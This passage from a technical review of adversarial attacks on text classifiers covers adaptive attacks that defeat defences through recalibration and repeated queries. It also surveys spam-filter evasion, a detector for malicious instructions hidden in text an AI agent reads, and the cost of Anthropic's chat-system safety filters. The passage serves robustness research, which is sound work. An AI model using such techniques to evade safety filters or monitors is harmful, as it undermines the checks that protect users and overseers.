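The effect of pretraining data is harder to isolate, because nobody in these studies pretrained the same model on different amounts of text. Llama was pretrained on several times as much text as OPT, and both families include a model with about seven billion parameters. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the Llama model was more accurate under attack on three of five datasets and the OPT model on two, with no gap larger than five points. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's very large pretraining set of 18 trillion tokens helps explain why its small and large models differed so little.

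Yang and colleagues directly tested the effect of the answer's form. They fine-tuned six sizes of OPT on IMDB, once to write the label as a word and once with an added layer that scores the labels. Under attack, the smallest model had 66.4% accuracy when it wrote the label and 62.2% with the added layer. The 13-billion-parameter model had 80.2% and 78.8%, and at two intermediate sizes the added layer did slightly better. Writing the label as a word therefore makes little difference by itself.

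Prompted models might instead benefit from not having been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on film reviews can teach a model accidental patterns in that dataset, which an attacker can exploit. To test this, researchers would have to run the same adaptive attack on prompted and fine-tuned versions of the same model.

### Cost per classification

A language model performs roughly two calculations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. The table applies this rule to a 200-token review, assuming a 100-token instruction for the prompted models and 1,000 tokens of reasoning in the last row.

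| Classifier | Tokens | Calculations | Relative to BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT, 110 million parameters | 200 | 44 billion | 1 |
| Fine-tuned Pythia, 11.6 billion | 200 | 4.6 trillion | 105 |
| Prompted model, 70 billion | 300 | 42 trillion | about 950 |
| Prompted model, 70 billion, with reasoning | 1,300 | 182 trillion | about 4,100 |

Response times show a similar gap. In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026), which had language models judge cases under the rules of a tabletop game, GPT-4.1 averaged 1.3 seconds per call and GPT-5.5 averaged 4.9. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 took 2.8 seconds without extended reasoning and 16.0 with it. BERT took about six milliseconds per AG News text in the ProTransformer tests, although the tasks and hardware were different.

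Replacing BERT with the largest Pythia model takes about as much computation as running BERT on 100 altered copies of each text and taking a vote.

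## Re-evaluations with attacks adapted to the defence

When an attack such as TextFooler fails, the classifier may correctly label every permitted edit, or it may mislabel many edits but return probabilities that don't lead the search to them. The standard attack scores look the same either way. An adaptive attack can help tell the two apart, because its designer knows how the defence works and builds the search around it.

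### Image defences that blocked the search

In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences for image classifiers. Seven relied on making the model's gradients useless to an attacker. New attacks broke six completely and the seventh partly. *DRIFT* (2025) summarises the two main techniques. If a defence had a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding, the attack ran the step normally but calculated the gradient as if the step had changed nothing. If the defence was random, the attack averaged the gradient over many runs.

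An adaptive test can also be too weak. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and others got past 13 published defences whose developers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

Most attacks on text classifiers choose edits by measuring how much each one lowers the probability of the correct class, instead of calculating gradients. A defence can therefore obstruct them by distorting the probabilities.

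### How near-certain answers hide the important words

A classifier computes a raw score $l_c$ for each label and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Changing it never changes which label has the highest probability, so the classifier makes the same errors. The table shows the film review from the first section at two temperatures. The "lead" is the raw score for "positive" minus the raw score for "negative".

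| Text | Lead | Probability of "positive", $T=1$ | Probability of "positive", $T=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 3.18 | 0.96 | 1.0000000 |
| "superb" deleted | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.0000000 |
| "gripping" deleted | 1.32 | 0.79 | 1.0000000 |
| "superb" replaced by "magnificent" | 1.99 | 0.88 | 1.0000000 |
| "superb" replaced by "wondrous" | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.0000000 |
| "wondrous" kept, "gripping" replaced by "absorbing" | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.0000000 |

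Classifiers usually store probabilities to about seven digits, so at the low temperature the probabilities in the first five rows all round to exactly 1. Deleting "superb" seems to have no effect, and "wondrous" scores the same as "magnificent" even though it is a better replacement. Suppose the attack keeps "magnificent" and then tries "absorbing". If the effects of the two swaps add up, "positive" still leads by about 0.9 and the label doesn't change. The search therefore misses the version with "wondrous" and "absorbing", which would fool the classifier.

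### The miscalibration study

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this happens in practice. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of short film reviews that other papers call MR, averaging results over three training runs. Lowering the temperature raised the model's average confidence in its chosen label from 97.08% to 99.98%. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%, but accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.82% to 54.35%.

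Training can also make a model this overconfident by accident. DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training first developed for images, uses gradient normalisation, which rescales every training update to the same size. Ordinary updates shrink as a model fits its data, so the rescaling probably keeps pushing the scores apart after the model has learned the labels. When Raina and colleagues added gradient normalisation to ordinary training and to PGD, the resulting models became overconfident too.

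They then recalibrated each model. An attacker who can see the raw scores can do this by collecting them for some ordinary labelled texts and choosing the temperature that gives the true labels the highest probabilities. The attacker runs the attack on a copy of the model with that temperature, then submits the resulting texts to the original. Any text that fools the copy also fools the original, because temperature doesn't affect the predicted labels. The table gives accuracy before and after recalibration.

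| Model | Clean | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.96% | 17.82% → 17.80% | 20.42% → 20.46% | 20.11% → 20.05% |
| Same model, low temperature | 88.96% | 54.35% → 17.82% | 59.29% → 20.45% | 65.60% → 21.64% |
| Ordinary training with gradient normalisation | 88.56% | 47.22% → 18.79% | 53.03% → 21.36% | 59.10% → 21.11% |
| DDi-AT | 87.90% | 56.54% → 18.36% | 61.07% → 23.08% | 66.73% → 22.89% |
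| PGD with gradient normalisation | 88.59% | 58.02% → 17.73% | 64.45% → 25.20% | 67.02% → 25.74% |

The low temperature lost its entire 36.5-point gain under TextFooler. DDi-AT's lead over ordinary training fell from 38.7 points to 0.5. PGD kept a little of its gain under the other two attacks; under PWWS, for example, its lead fell from 44.0 points to 4.8.

Recalibration barely changed the results for PGD and FreeLB without gradient normalisation, which had 19.92% and 19.51% accuracy under TextFooler. Distorted confidence therefore doesn't explain their gains, which are only about two points.

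Recalibration can also change which of two versions of a defence a developer would choose. When DDi-AT used seven search steps per training example instead of three, its accuracy under an ordinary PWWS attack fell from 61.07% to 40.06%. After recalibration, the seven-step version was more robust, with 31.21% accuracy compared with 23.08% for the three-step version.

The false gain was even larger on AG News, where lowering the temperature raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 84.79%. A classifier can therefore score higher under a standard attack than ROIC-DM's 78.7% on the same dataset without being any more robust than before. The two studies used different models and attack settings, so this doesn't show that ROIC-DM's outputs are distorted.

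The recalibration method also matters. Platt scaling, a common alternative, left the low-temperature model with 34.55% accuracy under TextFooler, with a standard deviation of 17.90 points across runs. A very high temperature, which pushes every probability towards 50%, raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 20.11% to 32.18%, and ordinary recalibration barely lowered it. To bring it down to 21.98%, Raina and colleagues had to search directly for the temperature at which the attack was most effective.

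Hidden signals may still obstruct some real attackers, because an attacker can't recover the lost digits if a service returns rounded probabilities instead of raw scores. But the attacker can still make adversarial examples against an ordinary model and transfer them. TextFooler examples made against ordinary DeBERTa cut DDi-AT's accuracy to 52.47%, which is lower than the 56.54% under direct attack but far above the 18.36% after recalibration. Transferred examples normally do less damage than a direct attack, so when they do more, something is probably obstructing the direct search.

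### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also propose a remedy: dividing the raw scores by a high temperature during training but not afterwards. The model then needs much larger gaps between its scores to reach the same probabilities, so an attacker may have to change the scores more. On Rotten Tomatoes, a training temperature of 200 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.79% to 26.83% and under DeepWordBug from 21.11% to 35.18%, both after recalibration. Clean accuracy fell from 88.56% to 87.55%.

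The remedy works less well on other datasets. On Twitter messages labelled with six emotions, the same temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.53% to 11.82% but cut clean accuracy from 92.72% to 85.67%. On AG News, a training temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46% to 23.50% with the full training set, but raised it from 32.33% to 38.33% with only 10,000 training articles. Raina and colleagues do not explain this difference.

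Much of BERT's 31-point gain from temperature scaling in Wang and Lin's benchmark might also disappear if the attack used recalibrated scores. Wang and Lin credit the gain to better-calibrated confidence. With DeBERTa on the same film reviews, the same training temperature of 10 added only 4.4 points after recalibration.

### Random answers and repeated queries

Random outputs mislead a greedy search in a different way. Suppose 50 synonyms for a word all leave the true probability at 0.80, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the 50 readings will average about 0.69. Because the probability appears to have fallen, the attack keeps a useless replacement and moves to another word. It may reach its limit on changed words before it finds a real weakness.

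An attacker can reduce the error by submitting the same text several times and averaging the answers. If two edits have true probabilities that differ by $\Delta$, and the attacker averages $k$ answers for each, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{k}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one answer and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.05$, this gives:

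| True difference between two edits | One answer each | Average of 10 | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 10% | under 0.01% | almost 0% |
| 0.02 | 39% | 19% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 44% | 33% | 8% |

A tester can therefore rerun an attack, sending each query $k$ times and averaging the answers, to see whether accuracy falls. This takes $k$ times as many queries, so a standard query limit can prevent the test from working. Hoang and colleagues, who developed AdvFooler, allowed 50 queries per word, or about 2,150 for an average AG News article. TextFooler needed 317 queries on average against ordinary BERT, so repeating each query ten times would take 3,170, which exceeds that limit.

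Researchers have already used averaging against image defences. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), an attack that averaged repeated answers succeeded almost 80% of the time against one randomised defence and 70% against two others. It succeeded less often against the paper's own defence, which randomly rescales the raw scores. But multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the label, so that kind of rescaling doesn't remove any adversarial examples.

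*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) points out a further limit of averaging, which reduces random variation but leaves any distortion that is the same in every answer. Recalibration can undo a distorted temperature, but other distortions may need an attack that uses only the labels.

### What this suggests about AdvFooler, masking and ROIC-DM

An attacker could probably weaken AdvFooler, which adds noise inside the network, by repeating queries and averaging the results. Hoang and colleagues prove that when the noise is small, each word's importance score varies randomly around its value in the undefended model. They acknowledge that repeated queries would roughly recover the original scores, but they did not test such an attack. On AG News, averaging would probably lower AdvFooler's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 50.1% towards ordinary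 BERT's 36.8%. Adding AdvFooler to FreeLB raised accuracy from 49.9% to 63.2%, and averaging could remove much of that gain too.

Hoang and colleagues tried a label-only attack, under which accuracy was 58.3% for ordinary BERT and up to 85.7% with AdvFooler. The attack starts from a heavily edited text that the classifier gets wrong, then moves back towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. Near the boundary between two labels, AdvFooler's noise can change the answer by chance, so the attack often moves too far back and ends on a text that the classifier usually gets right. Hoang and colleagues submitted each final text five times and counted the most common answer, so that chance errors were less likely to count as successes. An adapted attack would also repeat its queries during the search, and continue only while most of the answers were wrong.

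Averaging should do less damage to defences that mask words, such as RanMASK and Text Adversarial Purification. Their average answer differs from the undefended classifier's because masking removes some of the attacker's words from many of the copies. An attacker who averages would see the defended model's weak points more clearly, but some robustness should remain. RanMASK's certificates would still hold because they do not depend on how the attacker searches.

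Yuan and colleagues' ROIC-DM may obstruct the search in both ways, because it starts from random numbers and its final output is close to all-or-nothing. An attacker could run it many times on the same text and count the labels. If it outputs "sports" 70% of the time, the count over 100 runs has a standard error of 4.6 runs. A fall in the count would guide the search even if each output were all-or-nothing. The counts would be less informative if the labels varied little from run to run.

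An attacker with the model itself could avoid most of the randomness by entering a noisy label of four equal numbers at step 500 and reading the network's estimate of the clean label. In the formula for an ideal network, the exponential terms then cancel and leave the class probabilities for the text. This single step would give the attacker the gradual signal that the full process hides. No published work seems to test either attack, so it is unclear how far ROIC-DM's accuracy would fall.

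### Adaptive tests of text defences from 2025 and 2026

Adaptive tests of defences against synonym attacks are hard to find, as Alotaibi and Ahmed noted for DiffuseDef and the mask-and-refill defences.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) adds evidence from a related problem, detecting malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. Its detector performed clearly worse under adaptive attacks than under fixed ones on both benchmarks. Training the detector on simple paraphrases written by a language model made it more robust to much stronger adaptive attacks that were not in its training data. This weakens the objection that a defender must know the attack in advance, at least for this task.

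The attack in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) could be used to test defences that distort a classifier's probability scores, although it was not designed for that. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld first ran a modified TextFooler on film reviews and listed the word replacements that changed a sentiment classifier's answer, such as "brainy" for "brilliant". To attack a new text, they tried the highest-ranked replacements until the label changed, which succeeded 99.70% of the time with an average of 27.49 queries. This final stage seems to need only the target's labels, and the list can come from a similar model, so distorted scores should not disrupt it.

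Enhos and colleagues also built a defence that looks for the replacements on such a list and reverses them. It beat earlier defences against three of four standard attacks. However, an attacker who knew the list could choose other words.

### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of defences or architectures needs at least six controls.

| Control | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Recalibrate the scores before the attack | Extreme confidence that hides which edits help |
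| Repeat each query and average the answers | Randomness that misleads the search |
| Raise the query limit until accuracy stops falling | An attack that ran out of queries |
| Run a label-only attack | Any distortion of the scores |
| Repeat training and attacks with several random seeds | A lucky training run or a lucky draw of noise |
| Attack every component, separately and together | A weak part that the standard search misses |

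Results can vary greatly with the training seed. One version of DDi-AT averaged 50.59% under PWWS with a standard deviation of 21.23 points across training runs, so a single run could have made it look either strong or ineffective. The choice of which components to attack matters most when a system combines models. An attack on ROIC-DM, for example, should look for edits that fool both the encoder and the BERT advisor.

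No single control is enough, so the final score should count a text as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. If two attacks each leave accuracy at 60% but succeed on entirely different texts, together they leave it at 20%.

The next table compares the tests in the main architecture studies with the controls that would add most.

| Design | Attacks in the published results | Most useful additional control |
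|---|---|---|
| ROIC-DM | Two score-based attacks on 500 texts per dataset | Repeated queries, and a joint attack on the encoder and advisor |
| Prototype networks | Five direct attacks, and examples transferred from three other models | Recalibration |
| ProTransformer | Four score-based attacks, with several language models | Recalibration, and gradients through the new attention steps |
| DiffuseDef | Three score-based and two white-box attacks | Gradients through the denoising steps, averaged over many runs |

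The white-box attacks on DiffuseDef partly address the problem of distorted probabilities. Repeated queries would add nothing for prototype networks or Hou and colleagues' ProTransformer, because both always give the same answer for the same text. Recalibrating either would take little effort, and a tester could start by comparing their average confidence with that of the conventional model.

The transferred examples in Sourati and colleagues' prototype study also provide a partial check, because attackers made them without using the prototype networks' scores. The BERT prototype network was far more accurate on these examples than under direct attack by TextFooler, so it does not show the warning sign seen with DDi-AT.

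## Evidence from deployed classifiers, and when a defence is worth its cost

In most of the tests described so far, an attacker edits every text. A deployed classifier also receives unedited texts, often many more than edited ones, so a defence that lowers clean accuracy by one point can cause more errors than it prevents. This depends on how often attackers edit texts and which edits they use, and there is little public evidence on either.

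### Evasion observed in use

By 2004, spammers were padding their messages with innocent words. In John Graham-Cumming's experiments, random words got only 0.04% of the altered spam past the filter. The attack became much stronger with feedback, which he got by using a hidden image in each message to detect whether it had arrived. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he found a small set of words that worked. Email programs that don't load remote images prevent this feedback. In 2005, Lowd and Meek found that words typical of legitimate mail could get spam past a simple filter, but that retraining the filter stopped all their attacks.

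Google (2023) reports that attackers target the classifiers behind Gmail, YouTube and Google Play with homoglyphs (characters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letter "a"), invisible characters and keyword stuffing. Most defence papers test synonym swaps, which are not on that list. Google doesn't say how common each trick is, and synonym swaps may be missing because they are harder to notice.

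Google responded by replacing the part of the Gmail spam filter that turns words into vectors. The new part, described in *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), builds a word's vector from its characters and was trained to resist typos and character-level attacks. According to Google, the change raised the spam detection rate by 38%, cut false positives (legitimate messages wrongly blocked) by 19.4% and reduced the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83%.

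In this case, a more robust component came with fewer errors on ordinary mail and less computation. However, the figures are Google's own and are relative to starting rates that it did not give. They also combine disguised and ordinary spam, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with attacks.

### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Some had experienced evasion or poisoning (tampering with a model's training data), but respondents worried more about conventional security problems such as access control and stolen computing resources. Organisations had more defences if they had already met such threats or expected to become a target. When respondents judged an attack irrelevant, it was often because their application gave an attacker no practical way to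 carry it out.

The survey covers all kinds of machine learning, not just text. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and partly through online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Their sample may therefore know more about attacks than most practitioners, yet only 28.7% claimed knowledge of the subject.

Other studies also suggest that many organisations are poorly prepared. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, most of which lacked the tools to protect their models, detect attacks or respond to them. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 people and found that those with a security background were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference.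 There seems to be no published survey of how many operators of text classifiers use adversarial training, purification or any other defence covered here.

### Attacks that researchers ran on public models

Researchers have tested public models much more than they have observed real attackers. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) collected information on 45,688 text classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The 20 most popular accounted for 86% of all downloads. The researchers attacked a different set of 20, mostly pairs in which one model was a fine-tuned version of the other. They used six attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, on 100 texts from each of four review datasets.

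The attacks succeeded 52.7% of the time on average, with rates for individual models between 30% and 78%. These figures show that public models have the weakness found in laboratory models, but are a poor estimate of its size. Of the 18 models in the pairs, two had more than a million downloads a month and 11 had fewer than 1,000. Several were not built for English reviews, including one that handles Japanese and another that sorts financial text by environmental, social and governance topics. A film review has no correct label among those topics, so an "incorrect" answer to an edited review means little. Qin and colleagues also define the success rate as the share of all adversarial texts that a model gets wrong, which could include texts it would have got wrong before the edits.

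Their results on fine-tuning have the same problem. In the eight BERT pairs, attack success was 16.8 points higher on average for the fine-tuned model than for the original, while in the two Electra pairs it was lower. But the fine-tuned model often had a different task from the original, and two pairs are too few to attribute the difference to Electra's architecture. Of the edited texts that fooled an original model, 78.6% also fooled its fine-tuned version. This suggests that an attacker could practise on a public model before attacking a private one derived from it. However, the models misclassified more than half of all the edited texts, so much of that overlap could arise without any shared weakness.

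In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) attacked research models for five tasks, including propaganda and rumour detection. Unlike TextFooler, their attack keeps several partly edited versions at each step and develops the most promising. It can also delete words. They report a success rate above 99%, but the average over their three models and five tasks is about 97%, and the rate for BERT on rumours was 80%.

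Human judges found that only 7% of the edited texts they read kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. All the judged texts came from one fact-checking task, and 96% were attacks on a RoBERTa model with adversarial training. The automatic similarity score for that model and task was 0.84 out of 1, so it did not reflect most of the damage to meaning.

The attacker had to change the text more to fool the adversarially trained model. On propaganda, the older BERT-ATTACK succeeded 70% of the time against ordinary BERT and 32% against the adversarially trained RoBERTa. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time against BERT and 97% against RoBERTa, but the average similarity of its texts to the originals fell from 0.77 to 0.55. Its success rate alone therefore understates the effect of the training.

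### Disguised spelling

*Camouflage Is All You Need* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2024) tested edits closer to those Google describes. Its program picks out a text's keywords and alters them by replacing letters with similar symbols, inserting punctuation or reordering syllables. For example, it turns "fake news" into "f-a-k-e n-e-w-s". The program does not query the classifier, so this test is easier for the classifier than a search such as TextFooler's.

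They trained BERT on data in which the program had disguised different shares of the texts. The table shows its results on true and false posts about COVID-19. Each loss is the drop from that model's score on undisguised texts when every test text is disguised, either by the program used in training or by AugLy, a separate tool from Meta.

| Training texts disguised | Clean F1 | Average loss, same program | Loss, AugLy |
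|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.968 | 12% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.965 | 3% | 7% |
| 50% | 0.960 | 3% | 4% |
| 75% | 0.952 | 2% | 7% |
| 100% | 0.944 | 2% | 8% |

Disguising a tenth of the training texts removed most of the loss when the attack used the same program, and barely changed the clean score. It helped much less against AugLy, so here the defender does benefit from knowing the attacker's tool. On offensive tweets, the same training raised BERT's clean F1 from 0.778 to as much as 0.796, but reduced the average loss under disguise only from 8% to 7%. When the program disguised every training tweet in advance, training failed and clean F1 fell to 0.419.

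### What filters for chat systems cost

Developers of chat systems also use classifiers to block harmful requests and answers. These filters do a different job from a sentiment classifier, but their published results show the drawbacks a defence can have on real traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters for Claude, Anthropic's AI chat system. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic reports that the increase was not statistically significant. The filters also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

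Both the refusal rate on harmless queries and the added computation fell sharply in the next version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0. The earlier and newer refusal figures amount to 3,800 and 500 wrongly refused requests per million harmless queries, although they come from different traffic.

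Most of the saving in compute comes from using two stages. A lightweight check of the chat model's internal activations screens every exchange, and only suspicious ones go to a larger classifier. Many false alarms from the first check are acceptable because it doesn't refuse requests itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the new system, reports that the system uses one fortieth of the compute of a single classifier that reads each exchange in full.

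### When a defence raises overall accuracy

Suppose attackers edit a share $p$ of incoming texts. A defence lowers clean accuracy by $c$ and raises accuracy under attack by $g$. It loses $(1-p)c$ on ordinary texts and gains $pg$ on attacked ones, so overall accuracy rises when

$$pg > (1-p)c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) derived this threshold in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* as part of a larger model of attackers and defenders. In their example, adversarial training lowers an image classifier's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and is worth using only if attackers alter more than about 17% of the images.

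The thresholds for text are often lower because defences lose less clean accuracy. In the AG News tests that Yuan and colleagues ran with TextFooler, purification lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 point and raised accuracy under attack by 30.5, so it breaks even when $1/(1+30.5)$, or 3.2%, of texts are attacked. ROIC-DM without its advisor lost 2.2 points and gained 39.8, so it breaks even at $2.2/(2.2+39.8)$, or 5.2%. PGD training and ROIC-DM with its advisor had higher clean accuracy than BERT, so on these figures they help even if nobody attacks. The table gives overall accuracy for different shares of attacked texts.

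| Classifier | 1% attacked | 5% attacked | 10% attacked | 20% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.3% | 90.3% | 86.7% | 79.3% |
| PGD training | 94.2% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 83.1% |
| Purification | 92.6% | 90.9% | 88.8% | 84.6% |
| ROIC-DM without an advisor | 91.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 85.5% |
| ROIC-DM with a BERT advisor | 94.9% | 94.3% | 93.5% | 91.8% |

A defender who can retrain the classifier should compare purification with PGD training rather than with undefended BERT. Purification is 1.8 points less accurate than PGD training on clean text and 14.8 points more accurate under attack, so it is the better choice only when attackers edit more than 10.8% of all texts. ROIC-DM without its advisor overtakes purification when attackers edit 11.4% of texts. Under BERT-ATTACK, where ROIC-DM leads by only 1.9 points, that threshold rises to 39%.

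ROIC-DM with its advisor leads throughout the table, but the calculation is only as reliable as the accuracies behind it, which nobody has replicated. Even a small error in $c$ shifts the break-even point substantially. Purification breaks even at 1.6% if it loses 0.5 points instead of 1.0, and at 4.7% if it loses 1.5.

The threshold also depends on whether the classifier was trained on the kind of edits the attacker makes. For the COVID-19 classifier trained with 10% disguised texts, the threshold is about 3% if the attacker uses the same program that disguised the training texts, and about 14% if the attacker uses AugLy. Both figures treat F1 as if it were accuracy.

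Samsinger and colleagues' model includes running costs too. If the defence costs an extra $k$ per text, and a correct answer is worth $V$ more than a wrong one, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{c + k/V}{c+g}.$$

If purifying a text costs 1% as much as a wrong answer, the threshold for purification rises from 3.2% to 6.3%. For training methods such as PGD, $k$ is zero.

### Unequal harm and rare attacks

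These calculations treat all errors as equally harmful. In practice, a phishing message that reaches an inbox may cost someone their savings, while a newsletter in the spam folder costs very little. If an error on an attacked text does $r$ times as much harm as an error on an ordinary one, the defence reduces total harm when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+rg}.$$

| Harm of an error on an attacked text, compared with an ordinary one | Purification pays above | ROIC-DM without an advisor pays above |
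|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 24.7% | 35.6% |
| Equal | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| 10 times | 0.33% | 0.55% |
| 100 times | 0.03% | 0.06% |

The ratio can therefore matter more than the choice between these two defences. It can also be below 1, since a moderation system that wrongly deletes people's posts may do more damage than one that lets through an oddly spelled insult.

The AG News figures are also calculated as if attackers edit texts of every class. A spammer edits only spam, because nobody gains by making a legitimate message look like spam. The operator of a spam filter would need $g$ for spam alone, and $c$ separately for spam and legitimate mail, because letting spam through and blocking legitimate mail do different harm.

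A detector that blocks flagged texts has a further problem when attacks are rare. If it flags a share $d$ of attacked texts and a share $f$ of ordinary ones, the share of its alarms that are false is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + pd}.$$

As noted earlier, if attackers edited one in a hundred long film reviews, three in four alarms from Wang, Bao and colleagues' detector would be false. The share of false alarms would fall to 22% if attackers edited one in ten and rise to 97% if they edited one in a thousand. At one in a thousand, a service that receives a million texts a day would catch 836 of the 1,000 attacked texts and wrongly flag about 26,000 ordinary ones.

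As attacks become rarer, the number of false alarms hardly changes, so they make up a larger share of all alarms. Anthropic's newer filter refuses only 0.05% of harmless queries. If the detector flagged ordinary texts at that rate, 37% of its alarms would still be false if one text in a thousand were an attack.

### How attackers change the calculation

Both $p$ and $g$ can change, because attackers respond to the defence. In Samsinger and colleagues' model, an attacker keeps attacking as long as the expected gain exceeds the cost. If failed attempts cost almost nothing, attacking is worthwhile even at a low success rate, and the attacker edits every text under their control. The share $p$ is then the share of traffic that attackers control, which Samsinger and colleagues think could be as low as 1%. At that level, a defence with a threshold of 3.2% would lower overall accuracy even though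 attackers never stop, so it would be worth using only if errors on attacked texts do more harm than other errors.

When attacks are expensive, a defence can deter them by making them succeed too rarely to justify the expense. Suppose an attack on AG News is worthwhile only if the classifier gets more than 60% of the edited texts wrong. Under TextFooler, BERT gets 79.5% wrong without a defence and 49% wrong with purification, so attackers give up if the defender purifies every text. With no attackers, purification's only effect is to lose a point of clean accuracy. The defender is then tempted to turn it off, which would bring the attackers back.

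In the model's stable outcome, the defender purifies a random 64% of texts and attackers edit 3.2% of all texts. Purifying 64% makes the average error rate on attacked texts exactly 60%, the rate at which attackers gain nothing by attacking more or less often. The defender has no reason to change either, because 3.2% is the break-even share for purifying. This assumes that attackers control at least 3.2% of the traffic and that both sides know the relevant rates, which they rarely do in practice.

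*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. The defender should choose at random among several classification rules, and the attacker should imitate ordinary behaviour when the payoff from doing so is still high. Attackers who do this are also harder to count, which makes $p$ harder to estimate.

Attackers can also reduce $g$ by adapting their search to the defence. If an adapted attack halved purification's gain to about 15 points, purification's threshold would rise from 3.2% to 6.2%. If an adapted attack cut the gain of ROIC-DM without its advisor to 5 points, that model would improve on undefended BERT only if attackers edited more than 31% of all texts.
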